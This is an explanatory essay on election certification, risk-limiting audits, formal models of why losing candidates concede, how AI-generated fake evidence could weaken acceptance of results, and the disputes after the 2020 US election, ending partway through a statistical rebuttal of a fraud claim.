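# AI and the acceptance of election results and other institutional decisions

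## How a result becomes final and why losers accept it

An election result binds the people who voted the other way, much as a court's judgment binds the party that lost. Such decisions work only while the losing side treats them as settled. After an election, the beaten candidate steps aside, officials sign the papers, and voters live under a government they did not choose. Political scientists have studied this acceptance since the 1960s. Artificial intelligence affects it because acceptance depends a good deal on evidence, and AI has made it cheap to produce video, documents and arguments that look like evidence.

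Changing who wins an election is different from changing whether people accept the winner. Suppose Pratt beats Healy by 201,000 votes to 199,000 in a race for a seat in the US House of Representatives. To hand Healy the seat, someone would have to secretly move 1,001 votes from Pratt's total to Healy's. They could make people reject the result without touching a ballot, by circulating a fake video of election workers burning Healy ballots. Pratt would still have won, but Healy might refuse to concede, and half the district might spend two years believing that its representative stole the seat.

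Acceptance is not good in itself, though. If somebody really had moved the votes, Healy would be right to reject the result, and everyone who accepted it would be at fault.

In the United States, attempts to undermine belief in election results have been much easier to find than attempts to alter the count. *Election Security Claims*, a memo to reporters from the office of Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, collects the intelligence agencies' findings since 2016. The agencies found no sign that any foreign actor had tried to alter the technical side of voting in 2020. In 2024 they said Russian influence actors were behind fabricated videos that alleged illegal voting in Georgia and the destruction of ballots in Pennsylvania. ("Fabricated" covers both staging with actors and AI generation.) Warner is involved in the current fight over who should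 run US elections, but the agencies made these findings under presidents of both parties. More than 8,000 state and local jurisdictions administer the vote, which makes it hard to alter totals on a large scale without detection but does not hinder fabricated videos.

### From the polls to the seat

After the polls close, local election offices count ballots and publish totals as they go. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Results, Canvass, and Certification* (2026) explains that these totals are unofficial even when the screen reads "100% Precincts Reporting". A television network's projection of a winner has no legal force.

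The next step is the canvass, the official check and tally of local returns. Officials compare the number of ballots with the number of voters and add valid mail, overseas and provisional ballots. In Michigan, county boards of two Republicans and two Democrats do this work. *County canvassers begin certifying vote totals after midterm elections* (WKAR, 2022) describes them matching ballot applications against votes and resolving the differences, which can take the full 14 days the law allows. Totals can change during a canvass for ordinary reasons, and anyone who took the election-night figure as the final result may see the change as tampering.

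Officials in every state also audit the count against paper records, some before certification and some after. MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* counts thirty-six states that require a traditional audit and seven that require a risk-limiting audit. A traditional audit is usually a hand check of a fixed share of machines, precincts or ballots.

Certification is the formal act by which officials declare the checked returns final. Although board members vote on it, the law almost everywhere makes it a duty. The Michigan constitution calls it a "ministerial, clerical, nondiscretionary duty" and requires county boards to rely solely on the returns and any corrections to them. A canvasser who suspects fraud must therefore still certify and leave the suspicion to a recount, a court or a prosecutor. But certification in Michigan needs votes from both parties, so two members of a county board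 can block it. Few people worried about that until the 2020 presidential election, after which dozens of local officials around the country refused or threatened to refuse to certify results.

County boards in Michigan had until November 17, 2026 to certify that month's election, according to *Michigan Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026) by the advocacy group Protect Democracy. If a board missed the date, the Board of State Canvassers had to take over and finish by November 23. A county that misses the deadline pays for the state's work, and its whole board has to be present while the state does it.

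Many states have no such takeover rule and depend on the courts. The usual remedy is a writ of mandamus, which orders an official to perform a duty that the law gives them no choice about. State election officials, affected candidates and, in some states, ordinary voters can generally ask for one. Protect Democracy's *Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026) reports that courts in Arizona, New Mexico and Virginia have granted such writs in recent years, and that officials have promptly obeyed every order to certify so far. If an official disobeyed, a judge could impose fines for contempt and, in many states, appoint someone else to do the act at the official's expense. Officials also risk losing their posts. North Carolina's state board removed two members of the Surry County elections board in 2023 after they protested certification of the 2022 vote. Protect Democracy campaigns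 against refusals to certify, but the doctrine is old. Michigan's supreme court called it "settled law" in 1892, when it ordered local officials to canvass the returns.

A recount is a separate process, and states differ on what triggers it and when it happens. Michigan automatically recounts a statewide race if the margin is 0.1% or less. Arizona's threshold is 0.5%, so Pratt's win would trigger an automatic recount there. In Michigan, Healy would have to petition for one by 5 p.m. on the second day after state certification. New Hampshire certifies only after the recount deadline has passed, but Arizona's secretary of state must complete the statewide canvass on schedule even if a recount is pending, according to Protect Democracy's *Arizona Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026).

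Claims of fraud belong in an election contest, a legal challenge to a declared result. The Campaign Legal Center's *What Is Election Certification?* lists contests, recounts and audits as separate from certification. The loser chooses whether to bring a contest and has to produce evidence. A judge who finds the evidence strong enough can name a different winner or void the election, depending on the state.

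Seating the winner is the last step and the least bound by rules. State officials send certificates of election to Congress, where the Constitution makes each chamber the judge of its own members' elections. The Senate settles disputed seats largely by custom, as Talking Points Memo's *TPM's Comprehensive Guide To How Senate Swing States Certify Their Elections* notes, so a majority there has far more discretion than a county canvasser. Presidential elections also involve the Electoral College and its federal deadlines, and states must resolve any recount before they submit the names of their electors.

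### Why losers go along

A court order that makes a canvasser sign cannot also make Healy's supporters believe the count. The result also needs legitimacy, which is the belief that people should accept a decision because of how officials reached it, even if they dislike the outcome.

The political scientist David Easton gave the idea its standard form in *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965), which separated support for what institutions deliver from support for the institutions themselves. The lecture slides *Political Support* describe the first as "specific" support, which depends on results, and the second as "diffuse" support, a general and durable reservoir that a government can draw on when it disappoints people. Easton also distinguished the people in office from the regime, meaning the rules and roles under which they hold it. Healy's voters can think Pratt is a disaster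 and still support the system that elected her. Panel surveys in Germany fit this account fairly well. Specific support swings a good deal from wave to wave, while diffuse support is steadier, though some measures of it have slipped lately. Easton cautioned in 1975 that people also obey out of fear, so a country can be quiet without its people consenting.

The reservoir may come from people's sense that authorities treat them fairly. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, drew on interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. It found that feeling fairly treated by an authority mattered more to whether people saw it as legitimate than getting the outcome they wanted. Fair treatment included a chance to put one's case and a decision-maker who seemed neutral. The finding is encouraging for elections, since every election disappoints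 somebody and a fair procedure might make losing easier to accept.

It carries over to elections imperfectly, however. A defendant sees the judge, whereas a voter sees a polling booth for a few minutes and learns about the canvass, the audit and the court cases from other people. Voters therefore judge fairness mostly from reports. Causation can also run backwards, with people deciding that the procedure was unfair because their side lost.

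*Losers' Consent* (2005), by Christopher Anderson, André Blais, Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Ola Listhaug, examines the losing side's willingness to accept a result and compete again under the same rules. Part of the book uses the European Values Study of 1999–2000 to compare 18 old democracies with 15 post-Communist countries, according to the *Losers' Consent* project page from Listhaug's time at PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute. Winners tend to support the political system more than losers do, but the gap does not appear everywhere. Its size depends on who the losers are and the political setting in which they lose, according to Literal's summary of the book.

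Much of the research in this tradition measures attitudes, very often satisfaction with democracy. But a dissatisfied loser may still concede and run again, so a drop in satisfaction after a defeat is weak evidence that consent has failed. Conduct would be stronger evidence, such as a candidate refusing to concede after losing in court or a party no longer running in elections.

### What a hand check of ballots can prove

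Healy's supporters do not have to take an official's word that the machines counted correctly. In a risk-limiting audit, officials hand-check enough randomly drawn paper ballots to keep the chance of confirming a wrong outcome below a cap they set beforehand, called the risk limit. If the limit is 5% and Healy actually won, the audit has at most a 5% chance of stopping before the full hand count that would correct the result. MIT Election Lab warns that people often misread the risk limit as the chance that the announced result is wrong.

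The most efficient version is the ballot-comparison audit. Auditors draw a ballot at random, read it, and compare their reading with the machine's record of that same ballot. A misread ballot can inflate Pratt's lead by at most two votes, which happens when the machine records a Healy vote as a Pratt vote. Her lead is 2,000 votes, so if she did not win, the machines must have misread at least 1,000 of the 400,000 ballots, or one in 400. In that case, the chance of drawing *n* ballots without finding a misread one is at most (1 − 1/400)^*n*, which falls below 5% at just under 1,200 draws.

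Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark turned this reasoning into a pencil-and-paper rule in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-limiting Audits* (2012), which Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Indian Elections*, restate. If the auditors find no errors, they can stop once the sample reaches

*n* = 2γ × ln(1/α) / μ

where α is the risk limit and μ is the margin as a share of all ballots. The constant γ is a small safety factor, which Lindeman and Stark suggest setting at 1.03905. With γ at exactly 1, a single ballot that the machine had switched from loser to winner would force a full hand count. The padding lets the audit absorb such an error at a price. In a race with a five-point margin, one switched ballot adds about 136 ballots to the sample, and an error worth one vote adds about 27. The course notes *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* derive a slightly tighter formula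 that saves a ballot or two.

Where machines keep no record of individual ballots, auditors can use ballot polling, which samples paper ballots much as an opinion poll samples voters. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) puts the average sample at about 2,400 ballots for a five-point margin. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample needed, whereas in a comparison audit it only doubles it.

| Margin | Comparison audit, no errors found | Ballot polling, average |
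|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 ballots | about 600 |
| 5 points | 125 ballots | about 2,400 |
| 0.5 points | 1,246 ballots | about 240,000 |

*(Risk limit of 5%.)*

Pratt's race is in the bottom row of the table. A comparison audit could confirm her win from 1,246 ballots, while a ballot-polling audit would need so many that a full count would make as much sense. The formula does not include the size of the electorate, so 1,246 ballots would also be enough for a half-point race with 40 million voters, which skeptical losers may find hard to accept.

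Such an audit treats the paper ballots as the correct record of the vote. *Auditing Elections* defines an outcome as incorrect only if a full hand tally of the paper would show a different winner. The audit would not detect a ballot cast by someone who had no right to vote, eligible people turned away by poll workers, or a box of ballots that went missing before anyone listed it. Officials have to check eligibility and custody of the ballots by other means. Mohanty and colleagues call the audit "security theater" if the paper trail is unreliable.

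Stark applies the same phrase to Georgia. The state hand-counted its 2020 presidential ballots in what it called a risk-limiting audit, and its secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said this proved the machine count accurate. In *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, Stark (2024) compared the auditors' tally sheets for Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, with the published audit totals. At least eleven sheets, recording more than 3,900 votes, were missing from the totals, in a state that Joe Biden carried by fewer than 12,000. Georgia also requires in-person voters to use machines that print their ballots, and few voters check the printout, so even a perfect count of the paper might not show what they chose.

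Stark finds no evidence that the outcome was wrong, and the eleven sheets would have added about 700 votes to Biden's lead. He objects that the audit did not show the outcome to be right, and that Raffensperger conflated this criticism with the claim that someone stole the election. Conflating the two makes losing harder to accept, because it treats a loser with a reasonable complaint about record-keeping like someone who invents fraud.

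### Four routes for AI

AI could affect acceptance in four ways, some of which can also strengthen it. For example, software that can forge a memo can also help a clerk explain a discrepancy before a rumor takes hold.

- Making false evidence of fraud. This could be the ballot-burning video, a forged letter from a county clerk, or an anomaly claim, meaning an argument that an unusual pattern in the returns shows fraud or error. A canvass throws up plenty of harmless oddities to build one from.
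- Discrediting true evidence. Once everybody knows that convincing fakes are common, a politician can wave away a genuine recording as one of them, a gain that researchers call the liar's dividend. It serves an official who cheated as well as a candidate who lost fairly.
- Working inside the process, or overloading it. An election office might use AI to compare signatures, and its mistakes would give losers a real grievance. From outside, people might use AI to write more objections than a county can answer in a 14-day canvass. Activists have already challenged thousands of voters under state laws that make mass challenges easier, as Talking Points Memo reports.
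- Being blamed for the outcome. Losers may say that deepfakes or chatbots swung the vote and that the result should not stand. They can say so whether or not anybody used AI, and no hand count of the ballots can answer them, because the complaint concerns how voters made up their minds.

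## What formal models predict about AI and acceptance

Even if an audit persuades Healy that she lost, she could still refuse to concede. Since the early 1990s, game theorists have asked why losing candidates so rarely refuse. They usually start with a loser who cares only about power, not loyalty or fairness, and ask whether she would still concede. The main models do not mention AI, so predicting its effects requires working out which of their quantities would change if fakes and legal arguments became easy to produce.

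### Why a selfish loser would concede

In *Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski (1991) describes democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections". No higher authority can force a defeated government out of office. He argues that the government leaves because it expects to do better by waiting for the next election than by fighting over the one it lost.

*Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (Przeworski 1999) models elections as a repeated coin toss between two players who both know the odds. The winner takes more than half of a pie, the loser takes the rest, and they toss again when the term is up. The loser complies if the small slice now, plus the chance of bigger slices later, is worth more than a violent fight. The winner makes a similar calculation before agreeing to toss again. If both prefer to comply, the result is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain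 by breaking the rules alone. Przeworski argues that votes have an advantage over coins because they show how many people are on each side, and so who would probably win a fight.

*Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a 2006 draft by James Fearon, gives a formula for when two parties will both prefer elections to fighting. If one party would win a fight with probability *r*, and fighting would destroy a share *d* of what is at stake, both prefer elections when that party's chance of winning them is between (1 − *d*)*r* and (1 − *d*)*r* + *d*. For example, a party with a 70% chance of winning a fight that would destroy a fifth of what is at stake will accept elections only if its chance of winning them is at least 56%. Its opponents will accept them only if that chance is at most 76%.

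The historical evidence loosely fits the formal models. *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (Przeworski, 2014) covers more than 3,000 elections since 1788. Peaceful handovers were rare, but once a country had one, they often became routine. That could reflect self-interest, since each handover makes the next one easier to count on, but it could equally reflect habit.

Svitlana Chernykh's *When Will Parties Comply with Electoral Results?* (2011) offers a closer test, using elections in 22 post-communist countries between 1990 and 2009. Losing parties seem to have weighed their chances in future elections when deciding whether to accept a result. The quality of the election also mattered, but it cannot fully explain their decisions, because parties sometimes reject fair elections and accept flawed ones.

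### When a challenge pays

A loser can also fight a result in court or in the press, well short of violence. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Healy accepts the result if

*F* ≥ *qB* − (1 − *q*)*C*

where *F* is the value to her of competing again, *q* is the chance that a challenge succeeds, *B* is the prize if it does, and *C* is the cost if it fails. Let *F* be 40, *B* 100 and *C* 30. A challenge then pays once *q* exceeds 70/130, or about 0.54. If AI cuts *C* to 10, the threshold drops to 50/110, or about 0.45.

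Some such cut is plausible, because AI can draft petitions and comb through election returns for very little money. It has also made evidence cheaper to fabricate. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes how work that once needed a video editor or a voice actor now takes a prompt. A forger can also keep trying until the result looks right. But legal bills are only part of *C*. Healy may also lose donors and her reputation if a challenge fails, and AI does not obviously reduce those losses.

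The fall in the threshold from 0.54 to 0.45 is modest, and a challenge with a 45% chance of success is hardly frivolous. But the formula assumes that a challenger who fails never competes again. If Healy can lose in court and still run in two years, she keeps *F* after a failure and risks only *C*. The threshold becomes *C*/(*B* − *F* + *C*), which is 0.33 when *C* is 30 and only 0.14 when *C* is 10. A lower *C* therefore matters most where a failed challenger's career continues as before.

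AI could also reduce *F*. If fake videos convince Healy that officials will rig the next election too, competing again is worth little to her. In the original formula, halving *F* to 20 while leaving *C* at 30 lowers the threshold to 0.38, a larger effect than cutting *C* by two-thirds. *Why do election losers accept their losses* (2023), from the political science website Good Authority, describes how the loss of confidence can then spread to the other side. If one party tries to overturn a result by alleging fraud, its opponents may conclude that it would rig elections once in power. Their own *F* then falls, so they too have less reason to follow the rules.

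The formula doesn't include who won. If someone really moved votes from Healy to Pratt, Healy makes the same calculation, with a higher *q* if the courts work well. In that case, cheaper challenges help her get justice.

### Elections as a signal to everybody at once

Fearon thought Przeworski had left a puzzle. If parties only need a way to take turns, they could toss a coin or follow a rota and avoid the trouble of holding elections. Fearon's explanation for elections depends on citizens, who do not appear in the two-player version.

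Fearon's model has one ruler and many citizens. In each period, the ruler distributes part of a sum of money to citizens and keeps the rest. Citizens then choose whether to protest, at some personal sacrifice, and they remove the ruler if enough of them do. When everyone can see how the whole sum is divided, the threat of protest stops the ruler from keeping too much, and elections add nothing.

In a large country, though, people mostly see their own share. A citizen who gets nothing cannot tell whether others got nothing too, and a small protest may go unnoticed. Fearon proves that the only peaceful equilibrium under these conditions is a dictatorship in which the ruler keeps everything.

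Elections solve the problem of coordinating protest against a ruler in two ways. Their date is public, so everybody notices if the ruler cancels one. The result also combines what thousands of people know privately into a number they can all see. Citizens can therefore plan to protest if the ruler loses and stays, and a ruler who expects protest will leave office.

Fearon adds a version with a single citizen who cannot tell a thieving ruler from bad luck. Without elections, the citizen has to revolt whenever times are bad, because otherwise the ruler could steal and blame bad luck. If bad luck strikes one year in ten, the citizen revolts one year in ten. With elections, the citizen can vote the ruler out and needs to revolt only if the ruler ignores the vote.

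Fearon's "Self-Enforcing Democracy" (2011) considers two threats to this arrangement. The first is that a faction that controls the army may prefer to fight after losing an election. The second is subtle fraud. Everybody can see a cancelled election, but if citizens get different signals about whether the vote totals are accurate, they can no longer count on one another to protest. The paper's 2006 draft also says that elected rulers often dismantle democracy in steps too small to set off a revolt, and gives Vladimir Putin as an example.

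Fabricated evidence could leave an honest election in the same position as a subtly rigged one. Fearon's mechanism depends on each citizen expecting the others to agree about what happened, and a fake video could end that expectation without convincing a majority, since it would be enough for half the district to believe it. Pratt would then face an angry crowd even if she had won honestly, and if she had cheated, the confusion would protect her because people who recognized the fraud would not know how many others had.

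*Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) shows how the expectation of protest might make incumbents leave office even when election results bind no one. In the model, the result is a noisy public signal of the incumbent's popularity, which fraud can inflate. Each citizen knows their own feelings about the incumbent but not other people's, and protest gets safer as more people join. When the result is informative and citizens are not too polarized, the same result can lead to a large protest or a small one, depending on what people expect of each other. Citizens can then use a legal threshold, such as 50% of the vote, to form a shared expectation of how many will protest. An incumbent who falls short of it expects a large protest and leaves before it starts.

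If the result is uninformative or polarization is high, the threshold loses this role. The incumbent may still leave, but only because of the size of actual or expected protests, and perhaps after officially winning. The model therefore predicts that if AI persuades people that official results are uninformative, whether incumbents leave will depend more on protests and less on electoral rules. Little and colleagues also find that public signs of heavy fraud make citizens more willing to protest. In their model, those signs come from the press and monitoring groups, but convincing fake evidence could have the same effect.

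### Courts, commissions and observers

The threat of protest works badly in cases like Pratt's half-point win. Chernykh and Svolik (2015), in *Third-party actors and the success of democracy*, model an incumbent who may manipulate the vote, an opposition that may protest, and a third party such as a court, an election commission or an observer mission. Little and colleagues group an earlier version with models in which protest depends on what people know about the election. They note that such models treat the opposition or the public as a single actor. This leaves aside the problem of coordination.

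Chernykh and Svolik find that third parties, such as election commissions, help most in close elections, because the fear of a confrontation is then not enough to make both sides comply. A third party with a moderate bias toward the incumbent can suit both sides, plausibly because the incumbent would not agree to a commission that was likely to rule against them, and the opposition would ignore one that could never do so. Incumbents set up such bodies when they fear that a narrow win would lead to a damaging fight.

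If that is right, forged evidence against the referee should do the most damage in close races. A fake recording of a judge taking orders from Pratt could matter a great deal when 2,000 votes separate the candidates, but it would matter less after a landslide, because the losing side would expect to lose a confrontation whatever the judge did.

Trusted outsiders can also protect honest winners. Marinov and Hyde (2014), in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argue that reputable international observers discredit protests by "sore losers" as well as making it easier for citizens to unite against fraud. They report that patterns of post-election protest fit this argument. But observers have motives of their own, so a loser who distrusts them is not always unreasonable. Chernykh recounts that after Albania's 1996 election, Western observers defended their silence by saying that criticism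 would bring turmoil.

### What a video should do to belief

All of these models depend on what people believe about the count. Bayes' rule gives the standard for how far new evidence should move a belief. As another illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of elections are fraudulent, and that a damning video appears in 60% of the fraudulent ones and 2% of the clean ones. Cheap fakes then raise those figures to 90% and 50%. In 1,000 elections, that gives:

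| | Fraudulent elections with a video | Clean elections with a video | Chance of fraud, given a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes are rare | 30 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 61% |
| Fakes are cheap | 45 of 50 | 475 of 950 | 9% |

A video used to be 30 times as likely in a fraudulent election as in a clean one (top row). Now it is only 1.8 times as likely (bottom row), so it should change people's beliefs much less, even though fraud is no more common.

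Some people will not adjust and will still be 61% confident of fraud whenever a video appears. That will happen in 520 elections, 475 of which were clean. People who do adjust will avoid this mistake, but they will also put the chance of fraud at only 9% in the 45 fraudulent elections that produced a video, even where the video is real. If they protest only when they think fraud is more likely than not, no video alone will lead them to protest again.

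This caution produces the liar's dividend, a term that *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) takes from the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron and applies to war-crimes trials. A commander facing a video of an unlawful order can say that someone cloned the audio. In the example above, the dividend is the drop from 61% to 9%. A cheat can benefit from it without making any fakes, but making some would help, because every exposed forgery of ballot burning makes a real film of ballot burning less believable. Only experiments can show how large the dividend is in practice.

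A real electorate would contain both kinds of people. After any video, some would put the probability at 61% and others at 9%, whether or not the election was clean. Fearon's mechanism fails when people disagree like this, and here they disagree even though they all saw the same video.

### What the models leave out

Voters in the example all start at 5%, but Healy's supporters might instead start at 30% and Pratt's at 1%. When fakes are easy to make, a video should raise the first group to about 44% and the second to about 2%, even if everyone reasons well. Partisans go further, believing videos that hurt the other side and dismissing those that hurt their own, more or less regardless of how common fakes are. AI would give them more material but change few minds, so the example may overstate AI's effect.

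Little and colleagues say that they also leave out the strategies of opposition elites. Yet most of Healy's voters would hear about a ballot-burning video from Healy or her allies, who would also tell them how to interpret it. Chernykh points out that parties often form their view of an election long before polling day. Georgia's opposition, for example, was rallying for fair elections in April 2003, seven months before the disputed vote. When leaders have already decided to reject a result, later evidence mainly serves to justify the decision. The effect of AI would then depend less on whether voters can detect fakes than on whether a fairly small number of politicians find them useful.

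The models also leave out legitimacy. In *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?*, Przeworski considers self-interest enough to explain compliance and cultural explanations highly unlikely. But in an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies (*Professor Przeworski*), he calls the possibility of choosing who governs "an extraordinarily strong value". If people hold that value for its own sake, some losers will concede even when they would gain by challenging the result.

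### Making honest signals cheaper

The arithmetic that lets a video raise suspicion also lets good evidence lower it. Suppose a video shows someone altering the machines' totals, and belief in fraud stands at 61%. A risk-limiting audit with a 5% limit then confirms the result. If correct results always pass and wrong ones pass at most 5% of the time, belief should fall to about 7%. (An audit of the surviving paper could not answer a video of burning ballots.)

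Such evidence is persuasive because someone who cheated would find it hard to produce. AI could make the checks surrounding a paper count much cheaper, though it will not count the paper itself. Comparing tally sheets with published totals exposed the gaps in Fulton County's audit, and software could make the same comparison for every county. The losing party could run the software itself on images that officials post, so it would not have to trust anyone's summary. Venezuela's opposition showed the value of such records in 2024 when it published tally sheets from polling stations.

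Digital signatures, which let viewers check where a recording came from and whether anyone has altered it, could restore some of video's value as evidence. But if most genuine recordings carried a signature, viewers would have more reason to doubt unsigned ones. A poll worker who filmed real fraud on an old phone that couldn't sign recordings would then be easier to dismiss than before.

AI could also help monitoring groups cover more polling stations. Some evidence suggests that coverage matters. Fearon cites a study by Susan Hyde of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which monitors visited polling stations more or less at random. The incumbent did almost 6% worse, on average, at the stations they visited in the first round. But Fearon also cites a warning from Thomas Carothers, a scholar of democracy promotion, that a growing number of monitoring groups often produces confused signals.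 AI could add to this confusion, because a party could use it to invent a monitoring group and write a professional-looking report in an afternoon.

Better information does not always protect democracy. In a formal model by Grillo and Prato, voters' access to information has an ambiguous effect on whether leaders erode democratic institutions, as do checks and balances.

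## The aftermath of the 2020 US election

Donald Trump's refusal to accept defeat in 2020 is the most thoroughly documented attempt to reject a US election result. It came two years before ChatGPT's release, and generative AI played no noticeable part in it. Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232. However, he carried Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by fewer than 43,000 votes combined, and losing all three would have left the electoral vote tied. Because Trump had to overturn only a few state results, a challenge looked more promising than Biden's national lead of seven million votes suggests.

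### From election night to January 6

Trump had spent months telling his supporters that mail voting invited fraud, and Democrats used it far more than Republicans. Pennsylvania and Wisconsin did not let officials open mail ballots before election day, so much of the Democratic vote there was counted late. Election experts had warned for weeks that Trump's early leads would shrink. In Pennsylvania he was ahead by more than 600,000 votes on the morning after the election and lost by about 80,000. He had claimed victory at the White House before 3 a.m. that morning and said he wanted "all voting to stop".

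Prochaska, Bayar and colleagues (2026), in *New Election, Same Old Story*, describe that day at the TCF Center, a counting site in Detroit. In the early hours, someone filmed a man unloading a black case from a van and said it looked like a box for carrying ballots. The case held a newscaster's camera equipment. Later that day, a crowd pounded on the windows and chanted "stop the count!", and security staff covered the glass to protect the workers and voters' private information. People who already suspected fraud thought the windows had been covered to hide it. Within hours, the Trump campaign asked a judge to halt the count in Michigan.

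In Antrim County, a Republican area in northern Michigan, the first unofficial totals wrongly put Biden ahead by about 3,000 votes. The clerk, a Republican, had not updated all the equipment after late changes to some ballots, so the county's software credited votes to the wrong candidates. She corrected the totals, which then showed a comfortable Trump win. In December, a hand count of every presidential ballot in the county changed the margin by 12 votes. By then a private firm working for a plaintiff had claimed that the voting machines, made by Dominion Voting Systems, produced errors by design, and Trump had spread the claim. Although the canvass and the paper ballots had confirmed the corrected result, people who believed that machines had switched votes across the country still often cited the error.

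In Wayne County, which includes Detroit, canvassers found many precincts where the number of ballots did not quite match the number of recorded voters. The two Republicans on the board voted against certification on November 17, producing a tie, but changed their votes after hours of angry public comment. Trump phoned them that evening, and the next day they signed affidavits asking to withdraw their votes to certify, but the law did not allow them to do so. The mismatches in Detroit came to a few hundred ballots, and Biden had carried Michigan by about 154,000 votes.

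The state board met six days later. One Republican abstained, but the other, Aaron Van Langevelde, voted with the two Democrats to certify the results and said that the law gave the board no choice. His party did not nominate him for another term.

Trump and his allies also filed 64 lawsuits, according to *Lost, Not Stolen* (2022), a review by eight conservatives, including former judges and senators. Judges dismissed 20 of them before any hearing on the merits, the plaintiffs dropped another 14, and the other 30 were heard on the merits. Trump's side won only one, a Pennsylvania case that affected far too few votes to change the result. Supporters' frequent claim that the courts rejected the cases on technicalities is fair for some, including Texas's attempt to sue four other states in the Supreme Court, but not for the 30 heard on the merits.

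Trump also pressured state officials. He invited the leaders of Michigan's legislature to the White House, and they said afterward that they would follow the normal process. His lawyers asked Rusty Bowers, the Republican speaker of the Arizona House, to help replace the state's electors. Bowers asked for evidence and never received any. On January 2, 2021, Trump told Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, that he wanted to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Biden's margin.

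Republicans in seven states signed rival certificates as Trump electors, although the certificates in two of those states would apply only if Trump won in court. Trump urged Vice President Mike Pence, who presided over Congress's count on January 6, to reject or delay Biden's votes, but Pence refused. A crowd, many of whom had come from Trump's rally, broke into the Capitol and stopped the count for hours. When the count resumed, 147 Republican members of Congress still voted to reject electors from Arizona or Pennsylvania.

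Biden took office because enough people did their jobs, including several Republicans who had wanted Trump to win. If they had refused, the courts would have had to force state officials to act in time to meet federal deadlines, and no court had ever ordered a vice president to count electoral votes.

### The Maricopa review

In 2021, Arizona's Republican-led Senate took custody of the ballots from Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix and most of the state's voters. It hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida firm with no experience auditing elections, whose chief executive had promoted fraud claims. Workers counted about 2.1 million ballots by hand and inspected some for bamboo fibers because of a theory that someone had flown in ballots from Asia. The Senate paid $150,000 toward the review, and groups that supported Trump gave about $5.7 million.

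Cyber Ninjas' hand count gave Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Trump 261 fewer. Trump ignored the count, though in theory few things should persuade a losing side more than an unfavorable count by people it chose. He said the review had found undeniable evidence of fraud. Cyber Ninjas had also listed tens of thousands of ballots as questionable, mostly by matching voters against commercial address data, a method that is unreliable for people who share a name or have moved. County officials rebutted the list.

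By the earlier calculation, people who see a video suggesting fraud and then learn of a clean audit should have little remaining belief in fraud. But in Arizona, most people learned about the count from politicians, who could choose which parts of the report to discuss.

Less partisan checks agree with the official totals. *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of post-election audits in 856 jurisdictions across 27 states. The average error was a few thousandths of a percent, and the researchers found no systematic bias toward either candidate.

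### How voters and politicians built the story together

The best-known account of how the fraud claims spread is *The Long Fuse* (March 2021), the final report of the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of two university centers, a company that analyzes social networks, and a think tank's research lab. During the campaign, the partnership opened a "ticket" for each misleading claim that it or its outside contacts noticed. Of these tickets, 72% concerned attempts to delegitimize the results. Because the tickets covered only claims that the partnership looked for or received, this figure is not an estimate of the share of all false election claims online.

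The team found that some claims spread upward from ordinary people and others spread downward from politicians. An ordinary person would post something odd, such as discarded ballot envelopes, often out of honest concern. Influencers and partisan media then presented many such posts as parts of one plot, typically by inventing a motive, exaggerating the number of votes involved, or changing the date or place.

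Kate Starbird, a University of Washington researcher who worked on the project, calls this participatory disinformation. *Misleading Ourselves* (2024) explains that audiences work with influencers and political leaders to create and spread false claims, and that some of them do so unwittingly. Trump had warned about mail voting for months, which gave his supporters a story they could fit later sightings into, including that of a man with a black case.

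The Election Integrity Partnership's *Repeat Offenders* traced more than half of the retweets of 43 misleading stories on Twitter to original posts by 35 of more than 600,000 users. Retweets do not measure belief, but this concentration suggests that ordinary users would have reached far fewer people on their own.

The stories also resembled one another. Prochaska and colleagues studied 590 rumors from 2020 and 2022. The 455 from 2020 accounted for 32.4 million tweets. Most rumors combined an actor, an object and an action. In the Detroit story, election officials (actor) covered up (action) suitcases of ballots (object). Many rumors added a setting, such as the middle of the night, or a remedy, such as stopping the count. A language model can easily copy such a regular pattern. Election officials can also use it to guess which rumors are coming and publish the relevant facts beforehand,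 a practice researchers call prebunking.

In 2023, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused the partnership of helping the federal government censor Americans, particularly conservatives. The partnership had reported posts to social media companies and had been in contact with a federal cybersecurity agency. Its researchers replied that the companies made their own decisions and acted on only about 35% of the links it reported. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in a related case lacked standing, so it did not decide whether officials had violated the Constitution.

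The project's own findings support part of the criticism. The Election Integrity Partnership acknowledged that platforms applied their rules inconsistently, and that removing or labeling posts sometimes fed the belief that the platforms were "covering up the truth". Correcting election rumors can therefore reduce some of the trust that the corrections are meant to protect.

### Two statistical claims taken apart

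Some of the most widely shared evidence of fraud consisted of claims about statistical anomalies. Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021), in *No evidence for systematic voter fraud*, examined the most prominent of these claims and found that in each case the reported fact was either false or not unusual.

One came from Texas's Supreme Court case. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, said that Biden's chance of an honest win was less than one in a quadrillion, and cited an analysis by the economist Charles Cicchetti. Cicchetti had compared Biden's votes with Hillary Clinton's in 2016. In Arizona, Biden received about 1,645,000 votes and Clinton about 1,075,000. If each vote were a separate coin toss with fixed odds, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two totals by about 1,195 votes. The test statistic is then

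*z* = (1,645,000 − 1,075,000) / 1,195 ≈ 477

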